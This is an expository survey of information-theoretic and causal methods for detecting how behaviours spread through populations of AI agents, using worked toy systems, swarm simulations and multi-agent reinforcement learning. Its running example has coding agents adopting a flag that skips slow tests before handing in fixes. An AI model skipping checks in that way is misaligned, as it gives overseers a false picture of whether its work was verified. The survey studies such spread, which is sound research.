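# Causal and information-theoretic methods for tracing how behaviours spread among AI agents

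## What counts as a behaviour spreading, and the two families of tools

AI agents increasingly work in groups, where they send each other messages, write to shared memory, use the same tools or act in a common environment. A set of agents that can affect one another in any of these ways is a population. Populations sometimes show patterns that nobody specified for any single agent, which researchers call emergent behaviours. These can arise through spread, also called contagion, where one agent shows a behaviour because another showed it first. Researchers can check for spread with two families of tools. Information-theoretic measures use a record of what the agents did to measure how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's. Causal methods estimate how one agent's behaviour would change if somebody changed another's, most directly by making that change and observing the result.

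Suppose that ten software agents fix bugs in one codebase. At nine o'clock each of them runs the full test suite before handing in a fix. At ten past nine one agent adds a command-line flag that skips the slow tests, and by ten o'clock all ten add it. Plotted against time, the number of agents using the flag climbs like the count of cases in an outbreak. At least five explanations fit that curve:

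- Copying: the later agents read the first agent's message, or found its command in a shared log, and took it over.
- A shared prompt or base model: all ten run on the same language model with the same instructions, and that model drifts towards the flag once a session has gone on for a while.
- A common event: at five past nine the test server slowed down, and the flag became worth using for everybody.
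- Links between similar agents, which sociologists call homophily: the operator put agents with similar tuning in one channel, and they would have behaved alike in separate channels too.
- Independent discovery: the tool's documentation mentions the flag, and each agent found it there in its own time.

The list adapts one by Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, who ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey has jumped. Perhaps Joey inspired him. Perhaps the two became friends because both like thrills, or perhaps the bridge was collapsing under both of them. Shalizi and Thomas also split homophily by what an investigator can observe. A friendship that began in a thrill-seekers' club with a public membership roll leaves a trace, and a private taste for danger leaves none. For AI agents the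 private taste might be fine-tuning data that a vendor does not disclose. The distinctions have practical consequences. If Joey's example moved Ian, then restraining Joey also tends to keep Ian on the bridge, and if the friends merely share a taste, it does nothing for Ian. (Shalizi and Thomas go on to prove that observation alone cannot, in general, separate contagion from unrecorded homophily.)

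A compact notation helps to keep the explanations apart. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write the next state of agent *i* as

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\left(e_i^{(t+1)}, d_i^{(t+1)}\right)$$

where *e* is what the agent observes in its environment, *d* is what it receives from other agents, and *f* is the agent's own way of turning both into a new state. Copying runs through *d*. The slow server is a change in *e* that reaches everyone. A shared base model makes the functions *f* alike, and homophily means that the channels carrying *d* mostly join agents whose *f* is already similar. An agent that discovers the flag by itself needs only its own *e* and *f*.

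Several of these can operate at once. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it, and their decision depends on both that number and the post's content. It is therefore usually more useful to ask how much of a pattern came through *d* than whether any of it did.

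### Measuring dependence

Information theory begins with uncertainty. Let X be 1 in a round where the first of two agents uses some tool and 0 where it does not, and let Y record the same for the second agent. The entropy of X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

An agent that uses the tool in half of the rounds has an entropy of 1 bit. One that uses it in 99% of them has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, since there is hardly anything left to guess. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about Y, on average, for someone who already knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about the other:

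$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose each agent uses the tool half of the time and the two agree in 80% of rounds. Then both use it in 40% of rounds, neither does in 40%, and the two kinds of mismatch take 10% each. Without any knowledge of X, the uncertainty about Y is 1 bit. Someone who knows X can guess Y correctly four times in five, which leaves

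$$H(0.8) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

where H(0.8) is short for the entropy of an 80/20 split. The mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

Two different mechanisms can produce this table. In one, the first agent flips a coin each round to decide whether to use the tool, and the second watches it and does the same with probability 0.8 and the opposite otherwise. In the other, the agents never see each other. Each round, the operator's prompt randomly tells both to use the tool or both to avoid it, and each obeys independently with probability 0.887. They agree when both obey or both disobey, which happens with probability 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80. All four cells of the table match, so more rounds of the same record would not distinguish the two mechanisms. The measure also has no direction, because swapping X and Y leaves its value unchanged, as Schreiber (2000)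 pointed out in *Measuring Information Transfer*.

Mutual information also fails to detect a behaviour that has already spread completely. It can never exceed the smaller of the two agents' entropies, so *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) advises reporting the entropies beside it. After ten o'clock, when all ten agents add the flag to every command, each agent's entropy is zero, and so is the mutual information between any two of them. The evidence of spread is in the hour of transition, or in a comparison across many separate populations, only some of which adopted the flag.

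Conditional mutual information handles a third variable that somebody has recorded:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

Conditional mutual information is the number of bits of information that X adds about Y once Z is known. Let Z be the operator's instruction. In the shared-prompt case, the conditional mutual information is zero, because the instruction already contains everything that one agent's action could reveal about the other's. In the copying case, where there is no such instruction or it has no effect, the value stays at 0.278 bits. The measure would therefore distinguish the two cases, provided the investigator thought of Z and logged it.

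Transfer entropy brings in time. Schreiber proposed it as the number of bits that one agent's past adds to the prediction of another's next step, beyond what the second agent's own past already gives. With one step of history the transfer entropy from X to Y is

$$T_{X\to Y} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t, X_t) = I(Y_{t+1}; X_t\mid Y_t)$$

and the general form replaces the single past values with stretches of history of chosen lengths. Conditioning on Y's own past removes a common source of false alarms. Two agents that a scheduler runs in lockstep, tool on, tool off, tool on, have a mutual information of 1 bit. Their transfer entropy is zero, because each agent's last move already predicts its next one. The stretch of history has to be long enough for this to work. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, note that in principle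 it should be infinitely long, since otherwise some of the receiver's own memory can pass for transfer, and that in practice analysts must settle for a finite one.

Transfer entropy can be higher in one direction even when neither agent influences the other. If the second agent copies what the first did one round earlier, the transfer entropy is 0.278 bits from first to second and zero in the other direction. If instead the operator's random instruction reaches the first agent one round before the second, both values are the same as before, although neither agent has any access to the other. Schreiber found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in recordings of a sleeping patient, but added that both signals could be responses to a common external trigger. Conditioning on the trigger removes the problem only when the trigger is known. Lizier and Prokopenko distinguish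 how much *knowing* the source helps to predict the receiver from how far *changing* the source would alter it, and the two can disagree in either direction. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information at all.

An estimate from a finite record is almost never exactly zero, even when the true value is, and the standard remedy is a surrogate test. The analyst computes the measure on the real data, then shuffles the data to break the link being tested and recomputes the measure, repeating the shuffle a few hundred times. If the real value stands out from the shuffled ones, chance alignment is an unlikely explanation. *JIDT* (Lizier, 2014), a widely used software toolkit for these measures, builds the comparison by permutation, while *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) shifts the whole source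 series by a random amount of time, which breaks the alignment but keeps the source's own rhythm. The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value, which is 1/201, or about 0.005, with the 200 shuffles that Papadopoulos and Psannis use. Ten agents form 90 directed pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 would yield four or five false links on average in a population with no links at all, and a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 90 tests would take about 1,800 shuffles per pair. Pooling all rounds also assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistics of each series stay the same over the period, which is often untrue of agents that are still learning. Finally, passing the test does not rule out a common cause. The staggered instruction in the example above would pass easily, because the dependence it creates is real.

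### Changing something and measuring the result

An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. The experimenter can rewrite a message before it arrives, force an agent to use the tool, or plant a starting belief. Causal theory writes this as do(X = x). The notation belongs to structural causal models, in which every variable has an equation that lists its direct causes, and *External Validity* (2015) gives the operation in those terms: delete the equation for X, put the constant x in its place and leave all the other equations alone. Whatever used to determine X no longer does, so any remaining association between X and Y must come from X's effect on Y. The average causal effect is then the change in the expected outcome when X moves from 0 to 1:

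$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=0)]$$

With Z again as the operator's instruction, this quantity distinguishes between the two earlier mechanisms, whereas the table of joint behaviour could not.

| Quantity | Second agent copies the first | Both follow one instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information I(X;Y) | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Conditional mutual information I(X;Y given Z) | 0.278 bits | 0 bits |
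| P(Y = 1 given X = 1), observed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average causal effect of X on Y | 0.6 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows confounding, in which a common cause makes two agents look linked when neither affects the other. As *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains, the rounds in which X happened to be 1 differ systematically from the rest, because in most of them the instruction was to use the tool. The observed 0.8 is therefore a poor guide to what forcing X would do.

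An experiment is not always necessary. If Z blocks every path by which a common cause could connect X and Y, and is not itself a consequence of X, the analyst can average over its values. This is the back-door adjustment, which Lizier and Prokopenko take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

$$P(Y=1\mid do(X=1)) = \sum_z P(Y=1\mid X=1, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

For the shared instruction this gives 0.5 × 0.887 + 0.5 × 0.113 = 0.5, the same figure an experiment would produce. The adjustment relies on Z covering all the common causes, which no calculation on the log can confirm. An adjusted estimate therefore depends on the analyst's knowledge of how the agents were built, whereas an experiment mostly does not.

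The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. When one agent's treatment changes another agent's outcome, statisticians call this interference, and *Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) lists contagion among the mechanisms that produce it. Suppose an experimenter sends a note about the flag to five of the ten agents, chosen at random, and by ten o'clock all ten use the flag because the five told the others. The treated and untreated agents then behave the same, so the textbook estimate of the note's effect is zero, even though the note changed all ten. With interference, each agent has up to 1,024 potential outcomes, one for every way of distributing the note among ten agents, instead of the usual two. Interference is a nuisance in most medical trials, but it is what research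 on spread sets out to measure, so the experimenter has to design for it, for instance by comparing whole populations that received a note with whole populations that did not.

### Why AI populations in particular

Most of these methods were developed in physics, neuroscience, epidemiology and the social sciences. Ferrarotti and colleagues make the most explicit call to apply both families to populations of language-model agents, in a January 2026 position paper that contains no experiment. Their term "interactionist" refers to an old debate in psychology over whether people's behaviour comes from stable traits or from the situation. For a language-model agent, the traits are what training has put into its weights, and the situation is its prompt together with everything other agents have said to it. They argue that collective behaviour comes from the two in combination, so testing agents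 one at a time cannot predict it.

They want causal methods for two jobs. One is tracing how malicious, deviant or unintended behaviour arises and spreads through a system of agents, including which agent, trait or pattern of interaction is responsible. The other is evaluating rules, such as a safety constraint on the agents or a limit on who may talk to whom, by their effect on the collective. They acknowledge that interference makes both harder. However, a researcher can restart a recorded run of software agents from a chosen point with one thing changed, which is called a replay, whereas nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Because the agents' outputs are partly random, an estimate needs many replays.

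They hope information theory can provide a common language. Mutual information between agents' outputs would be a sign of shared norms, entropy across outputs would be a sign of innovation, and transfer entropy would help find leaders, followers and cascades. They note that researchers must first turn the agents' text into tokens, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or probabilities, and that entropies are hard to estimate when the embeddings are long. They also count transfer entropy among "causal measures", which is too loose. Papadopoulos and Psannis, who tested transfer entropy on agents with no connection, hold that neither it nor mutual information is enough to support a claim about interventions. Using mutual information to detect norms also needs care, because a norm that every agent follows in every round gives a value of zero.

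One objection to the programme is that if all current models learned from similar data and were tuned in similar ways, they may behave alike wherever they are, leaving little spread to trace. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that identical models can still end up in different collective states depending on starting conditions and on who interacts with whom, and they cite experiments in which groups developed a bias that the individual agents did not have. This reply seems right, but it shows only that interaction can matter, not how much it mattered in any given case.

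Much of the confusion about such cases comes from mixing up three questions. The first is whether the agents' behaviour is related at all, which mutual information and a surrogate test can answer from a log. The second is who affected whom, which requires identifying both the direction and the route of influence. Transfer entropy can suggest candidates, but only an intervention on a particular agent or channel, or an adjustment for every common cause, shows that influence took a given route. The third is what would have happened if the first agent had never used the flag, which can't be determined just from knowing who affected whom.

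Suppose the test server did slow down at five past nine, the first agent found the flag, and the other nine copied it from the shared log. If somebody had blocked the first agent, the slow server would probably have led another to find the flag a few minutes later, and all ten would still have been using it by ten o'clock. Removing the agent that started the habit would not bring back the full test suite, so an operator who wants that would do better to fix the server.

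## Systems with known rules: toy examples and simulated swarms

Small artificial systems are good for checking the measures because whoever writes the rules already knows which agents affect which. Three such systems, each with two agents that can be in state 0 or 1, show how transfer entropy and causal effect can differ.

### Three systems small enough to work by hand

*Delayed copies.* This is the staggered instruction from the previous section without its noise. A source S flips a fair coin at every step. Agent X repeats each flip one step later, and agent Y repeats it two steps later:

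$$X_t = S_{t-1}, \qquad Y_t = S_{t-2}$$

Y's next state is the state of S at time *t* − 1, which is also X's current state. Y's current state comes from an older flip, so it doesn't help predict the next one. The uncertainty about Y's next state is therefore 1 bit without X and 0 with it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-state agent. But forcing X to 1 doesn't change Y, because Y takes its state from S, so X has zero causal effect on Y.

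Two birds that follow the same leader can move alike without affecting each other. If one reacts to the leader a little more slowly, its movement is a delayed copy of the other's, and the transfer entropy from the faster bird to the slower one is positive. *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools*, a review of research on animal groups, mentions such a pair, but it is too optimistic in recommending transfer entropy for telling influence from correlation.

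*Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) analyses a chain in which Z drives Y and Y drives X. The transfer entropy from Z to X is positive even though Z has no direct link to X, and it drops to about zero after conditioning on Y as well. For the delayed copies, the analyst must also choose the right lag, because conditioning on S at time *t* − 1 removes the false link, but conditioning on the latest flip leaves the full bit unchanged.

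*The toggle.* This example comes from *Information Flows?*. X flips a fair coin at every step, and Y follows the rule

$$Y_{t+1} = X_t \oplus Y_t$$

where ⊕ (exclusive or, XOR) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Y behaves like an agent with an on/off setting, which switches whenever X sends a 1 and stays put whenever X sends a 0. X's message alone tells an observer whether the setting will change, but not what it will be, so the mutual information between X's message and Y's next state is zero. Y's current setting alone is equally useless. Together they determine the next state completely, and the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit.

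The average causal effect is also zero, since Y's next state is 1 half of the time whether we force X to 0 or to 1. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject the average causal effect as a measure of causal strength because of XOR, where X obviously matters for each fixed setting of Y. The choice of variable is part of the problem. If the log recorded whether Y changed instead of its new state, X's message would carry 1 bit about it.

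*The swap.* Each agent copies the other's last state:

$$X_{t+1} = Y_t, \qquad Y_{t+1} = X_t$$

Suppose two agents, X and Y, copy each other's state at every step. If one starts at 0 and the other at 1, both alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Each agent's own past perfectly predicts its next state, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet flipping X once changes Y at the next step, and the disturbance then passes back and forth between them indefinitely. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare this system with one in which each agent ignores its partner and inverts its own state. The two systems produce identical logs, so no calculation on a log can distinguish them.

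It might seem that the zero depends on perfect copying, but a little noise doesn't rescue the measure. Suppose each copy goes wrong with probability ε. Y's present state then predicts X's next one with error rate ε. X's own state two steps earlier has passed through two noisy copies, so it predicts with error rate 2ε(1 − ε). In the long run the transfer entropy is

$$T_{Y\to X} = H\big(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big) - H(\varepsilon)$$

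with H(ε) again short for the entropy of a split between ε and 1 − ε.

| Copies that go wrong | Average causal effect | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.211 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.060 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.009 bits |

The causal effect approaches its maximum while the transfer entropy falls towards zero. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) gives the same limit of zero for directed information, which is essentially a sum of transfer entropies.

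Transfer entropy, like mutual information, falls once agents agree. It also falls when they settle into any other pattern that each agent's own history predicts. Every agent might still be ready to follow any other agent that changed, so an operator would be wrong to conclude from the fall that they had stopped influencing each other.

### Predicting a state and changing it

Lizier and Prokopenko's distinction between knowing a source and changing it needs a measure for the second half, and they take it from Ay and Polani. Hydrologists who want to know where a river's water goes put in a dye that the river does not normally contain. Ay and Polani do the equivalent with interventions, and call the result information flow. For a flow from X to Y, with a set of other variables Z also fixed from outside, it is

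$$I(X\to Y\mid do(Z)) = \sum_z p(z)\sum_x p(x\mid do(z))\sum_y p(y\mid do(x,z))\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid do(x,z))}{\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid do(z))\,p(y\mid do(x',z))}$$

The fraction compares Y's behaviour after forcing X to one value with Y's behaviour averaged over the values X would have taken. If forcing X makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. When Z contains everything else that directly affects Y, only the direct effect of X remains. In the table below, Z is Y's present state.

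| System | Mutual information, X now and Y next | Transfer entropy, X to Y | Information flow, X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed copies | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Toggle | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each agent inverts itself | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the two measures on a larger system, an elementary cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that are each on or off. All the cells update at once, each based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, number 54, a cell changes state if at least one neighbour is on and otherwise stays the same. Most of the row settles into a background that repeats every four steps, and small patterns called gliders travel across it.

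The average transfer entropy for influence moving one cell to the right per step was 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the other neighbour. The average information flow was 0.523 bits. Much of the gap comes from the background, where a cell is almost perfectly predictable from its past, so transfer entropy nearly vanishes, as in the swap. Information flow does not, because a single two-state cell couldn't keep up a four-step cycle by itself. Neighbouring cells sustain the cycle for each other, and forcing the state of one would break it. At the gliders, transfer entropy is high in the direction of travel, but information flow is about the same as in the background because the same rule operates everywhere.

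Those transfer entropies used 16 steps of each cell's history. With one step, and still conditioning on the other neighbour, the average was 0.521 bits, close to the information flow. The noisy swap behaves similarly. At a 1% error rate, its transfer entropy is 0.919 bits with one step of history, equal to the information flow, but only 0.060 bits with two. The usual advice to take as long a history as possible therefore does not suit every purpose. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend a long history for following a signal along links already known to be causal. For finding the links when nobody can intervene, they recommend including only the past states of the receiver that directly affect its next state, and conditioning on all its other causes.

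Both parts of that advice matter. When they measured transfer across two cells per step, which the rule makes impossible, the ordinary transfer entropy still showed a convincing pattern. The pattern disappeared only when they conditioned on the right neighbours. The substitute also fails if crucial combinations never occur. Their example is a short circuit that causes a fire only near flammable material. If nobody ever observes a short circuit near flammable material without another source of fire present, conditioning cannot reveal the link.

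Janzing and colleagues object to information flow because fixing Z can also fix X if X is nearly a copy of Z, and the flow from X then drops to zero even though X still affects Y. They propose instead to cut the link from X to Y and feed Y's end with values drawn at random from X's usual distribution. The link's strength is how far this moves the system's joint distribution, measured as a relative entropy in bits. With agents, a relay could do this by replacing each message with a random one from the same sender's log. Under their postulates, a copying link like the one in the swap has a strength of 1 bit. They also prove that conditional mutual information never exceeds this strength, provided the causal graph is right, and falls far below it when Y's causes are near-copies of each other.

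Even this measure averages over the values X actually takes, so it is zero if X has never varied. Janzing and colleagues therefore separate factual influence from potential influence, the most that X could convey to Y if somebody varied X freely. When all the agents in a team use the flag, they may have no factual influence left on one another but a great deal of potential influence. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure factual influence because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. But I think potential influence is more relevant to an operator worried about what a compromised agent could do to the others.

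*Information flow and causality as rigorous notions ab initio* (Liang, 2015) instead derives information flow from a system's equations. The flow from one component to another is provably zero whenever the second component's equation does not contain the first. That would settle the case of the delayed copies immediately, but the general derivation requires the equations, which an investigator of a real population does not have.

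### Whose information is it?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield base their critique in *Information Flows?* on a strict definition, under which information flows from X to Y only if something now in Y has a cause that lies solely in X's past. The toggle doesn't meet this definition. Whichever agent's past we condition on first, the other agent appears to supply the whole bit. Neither agent gives any information alone, so crediting the bit to X overstates the flow.

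A third agent produces the opposite error. Suppose X and Y both flip coins and Z takes the XOR of their last flips. The transfer entropy from X to Z is zero, as is that from Y to Z, although X and Y together determine Z completely. Conditioning on the other sender raises each value to 1 bit, so 2 bits seem to enter an agent that can hold only one. They argue that the underlying mistake is to treat conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on Y removes the information about the target that X and Y both provide (redundancy), but it also adds the information they provide only jointly (synergy), and a single total doesn't separate the two changes.

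The three-agent example has no arrows when drawn as a network of pairwise transfer entropies. James, Barnett and Crutchfield recommend testing for joint dependence before drawing a population as a network of arrows, and using hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two nodes.

They also conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure has the same defect. This is true for the toggle, where the flow is 1 bit from X with Y fixed and 1 bit from Y with X fixed. But the critique is about which variable gets the credit, and many investigators have the simpler question of whether changing X would ever change Y. The information flow correctly shows that it would.

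In their critique, James, Barnett and Crutchfield still accept transfer entropy as a measure of how much one series reduces uncertainty about another. Lizier and Prokopenko avoid the double counting by adding the sources one at a time and conditioning each on those before it. In the three-agent example, this gives 0 bits from X and then 1 from Y, for a correct total of 1, though the split depends on the order. James, Barnett and Crutchfield concede slightly too much when they state that a positive transfer entropy certainly implies some kind of influence, since the delayed copies are a counterexample.

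### Following a cascade through a simulated swarm

An average over a whole record can't show when or where something spread. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore use the local transfer entropy, which is the quantity inside the average at a single step:

$$t_{X\to Y}(n+1) = \log_2\frac{p\left(y_{n+1}\mid y_n^{(k)}, x_n\right)}{p\left(y_{n+1}\mid y_n^{(k)}\right)}$$

The superscript *k* marks the receiver's last *k* states. The value is positive if X's state made what Y did next more likely, and negative if it made it less likely. The agent in the previous section copies another with probability 0.8. Each time it copies, the local value is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits, and each time it does the opposite, the value is log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits. Weighted by how often each happens, these average to the 0.278 bits found earlier.

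Local values are particularly useful for rare events. Suppose an agent sends an unusual command once in a thousand rounds, and the receiver, which otherwise acts at random, always obeys it. The average transfer entropy is about 0.001 bits, but the local value in the round with the command is about 1 bit. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* uses a similar example to argue for measuring influence event by event.

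Wang, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying and Tracing Information Cascades in Swarms*, used local transfer entropy to follow cascades through a swarm of simulated animals. Each individual has three concentric zones around it. It turns away from others in the innermost zone, aligns with those in the middle one and heads towards those in the outer one, and its desired direction is a weighted combination of these three responses. Because every individual follows the same rule, Wang and colleagues could estimate the probabilities by pooling observations of relative positions and velocities from the whole swarm. For each individual, they averaged the local transfer entropy from every neighbour within a certain radius, also conditioning on another contributor. They then coloured the individuals by this average to map the swarm at each moment. They also computed active information storage,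 which measures how much an individual's past reveals about its next state.

In the first experiment the swarm started as a square. Changes began at the edge and moved inwards, and average transfer rose slightly. When the changes reached the centre, some individuals there took on high local values, and a new wave spread outwards and died away. Storage peaked at about that time. Next, individuals that had begun to move coherently formed a front, and average transfer peaked. It then declined as the swarm settled into a steady formation.

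The second experiment started with three separate squares that merged. Storage peaked when they became one group, and transfer peaked later, as before. During the merger, values were negative in a band on the left of the swarm, where the pull of the others ran roughly against the swarm's motion, and positive in a band on the right, where the pull and the motion were in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues present this as the first direct information-theoretic evidence, in simulation, for the old conjecture that information cascades travel through swarms in waves. They explicitly make no claim about causal flows. Since individuals in the model react to their neighbours, it is reasonable to read a moving band of high transfer as spreading influence. The size of any one link is less certain, because two neighbours may both be reacting to a third at different speeds, the same problem as with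 delayed copies. They could have tested influence more directly by nudging one individual at the edge, rerunning the simulation and subtracting one run from the other. They mention that one could change terms of the equations to estimate the effect of interactions, but chose the simpler approach. Individuals in the steady formation still respond to their neighbours, and a nudge would still spread, so the decline in transfer at the end should not be read as a loss of influence.

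### Where transfer is highest

Information transfer in the swarm peaked as it moved towards order. In *Information flow in a kinetic Ising model peaks in the disordered phase* (2013), Barnett, Lizier and colleagues conjectured that information flow generally peaks on the disordered side of such transitions, before order sets in. Earlier work had found that mutual information peaks at the transition itself. Barnett and colleagues confirmed their conjecture for a two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of magnets, or spins, that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At high temperatures random flips keep the grid disordered, and below a critical temperature most spins come to point the same way. The researchers measured global transfer entropy, which is how much the whole grid adds to the prediction of one spin beyond what that spin's own past provides.

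*Anatomy of a Spin* (2015) puts the peak at about 2.354, just above the transition, which is at about 2.269 in the same units. It also finds a second peak, apparently at the same temperature as the first, in the share of each spin's randomness that becomes information shared with other spins. *Rényi Information flow in the Ising model with single-spin dynamics* (Deng, Wu and Guo, 2014) found the global peak in the disordered phase under two different rules for flipping spins, so this does not seem to depend on the details of the update.

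The peak is easiest to explain in the Potts model, which allows more than two directions per spin. *Information Flow in First-Order Potts Model Phase Transition* (2018) points out that transfer happens only at the borders between clusters, because inside a cluster, where all neighbours point the same way, a spin's own past already predicts it. As the temperature falls, each spin's influence on its neighbours grows, but the borders shrink. Total transfer is roughly the product of influence and border length, so it is zero both in complete disorder, where spins do not influence each other, and in complete order, where influence is strong but no borders remain.

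A rise in transfer entropy may not warn that a population of agents is about to converge on one behaviour. Barnett and colleagues suggested that it might warn of transitions such as a market crash or an epileptic seizure, but it did not do so in the Vicsek model, which Brown and Bossomaier (2018) simulated in *Information flow in finite flocks*. The model, in which moving particles align with their neighbours subject to noise, resembles a population of agents more than a magnet does. Over long observation times, global transfer entropy had no peak on the disordered side of the transition and stayed constant from the transition down to very low noise. Over shorter times it peaked at the transition itself, too late for a warning.

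### Why these systems were easy

The investigators knew the rules, so they could choose the right neighbours to condition on and tell true links from false ones. The rules also stayed fixed during data collection, whereas drift in a time series alone can produce false links.

*Consensus between Epistemic Agents is Difficult* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2022) analysed two noisy processes that influence each other, one responding 1.5 times as strongly as the other. Transfer entropy was larger in one direction with frequent samples and in the other with infrequent samples, even though the equations stayed the same. The number of past samples included in the analysis could also reverse which direction was larger, though its effect was weaker. An automaton's clock gives the right time step, but a team of agents that reply after two seconds or twenty minutes has no such clock.

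Studying real animals requires more choices of method than studying simulated ones. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*, a study of fish, used each fish's last three headings, a delay of 100 milliseconds and an estimator for continuous data based on the four nearest samples. It produced one group-wide average per stretch of swimming and did not show which fish turned after which.

Above all, the toy systems have few states and can run for as long as needed. Sixteen steps of a two-state cell's history allow 65,536 different pasts, and adding the states of two neighbours makes 262,144 situations, each with a probability to estimate. A simulation can generate enough data to do this. For language-model agents, even if messages are sorted into just ten kinds, three steps of the receiver's history and one message from the sender make 10,000 situations, and a log of a few hundred messages will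 contain no examples of nearly all of them.

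## Messages between reinforcement-learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward and adjusting its neural network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The result is a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Some researchers add a channel on which agents can send each other one of a few symbols at every step. Sending a symbol does not directly reduce an agent's reward, and economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. The symbols have no preset meaning. Symbol 3 might come to mean "apples ahead" because one agent has learned to send it when apples are in view and another has learned to go there on receiving it.

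Such a channel is convenient for studying influence because the receiver's policy is a program, so an experimenter can compute how it would respond to any message, including ones the sender never sent. The hard part is choosing a comparison that shows whether the receiver used the message it got.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents do. Take two agents, *k* and *j*, where *k* acts first and *j* sees the action. The calculation has four steps:

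1. Compute the probabilities of *j*'s possible actions, given what *k* actually did.
2. Substitute the other actions that *k* could have taken in the same situation, and compute *j*'s probabilities again for each.
3. Average all these probabilities, weighting each case by how likely *k* was to take that action.
4. Reward *k* by the divergence between the result of step 1 and the average.

In symbols, with *s* for the situation and ã for a substituted action, the reward is

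$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j\mid a^k,s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a^j\mid \tilde a^k,s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s^j)\right]$$

where D (the relative entropy) is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Suppose *k* can see an orchard that *j* can't, and walks towards it 20% of the time. If *k* walks, *j* goes there too with probability 0.9, and if *k* stands still, *j* goes with probability 0.2. The overall probability that *j* goes is therefore 0.34. *k*'s reward for walking is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.34) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.66) = 0.99 bits, and its reward for standing still is 0.07 bits. The average reward, weighted by how often *k* does each, is 0.25 bits, which is the mutual information between the agents' actions in that situation. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information in general. An agent that always does the same thing gets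 no reward, so the reward measures what the previous section called factual influence.

Unlike mutual information computed from a log, this measure can separate influence from a common cause, because its probabilities come from feeding substituted actions into *j*'s policy while everything else stays the same. The method requires *k* to act before *j*, so the basic version divides the agents into influencers and influenced. It also requires access to *j*'s policy and a record of everything else that affects *j*'s choice, including the memory inside its network. Jaques and colleagues had all of this because they built the agents, but an operator whose agents come from several vendors would not.

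A later version of the method does not need access to *j*'s policy. Each agent learns a model that predicts the others from observing them, and tests the substitutions on that model. The causal interpretation then rests on observational data. It holds if the model's inputs include everything that determined *k*'s action, because any remaining variation in that action is random. But the model must also be accurate for actions that *k* almost never takes in a given situation, for which it has very little data.

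Jaques and colleagues tested the reward with groups of five agents in two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which leaves less time for picking. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many. The group's total reward at the end of training was as follows.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 89 | 485 |
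| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence reward beat standard training, but none beat the earlier method in both games. Jaques and colleagues left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because the other agents then do misleadingly well.

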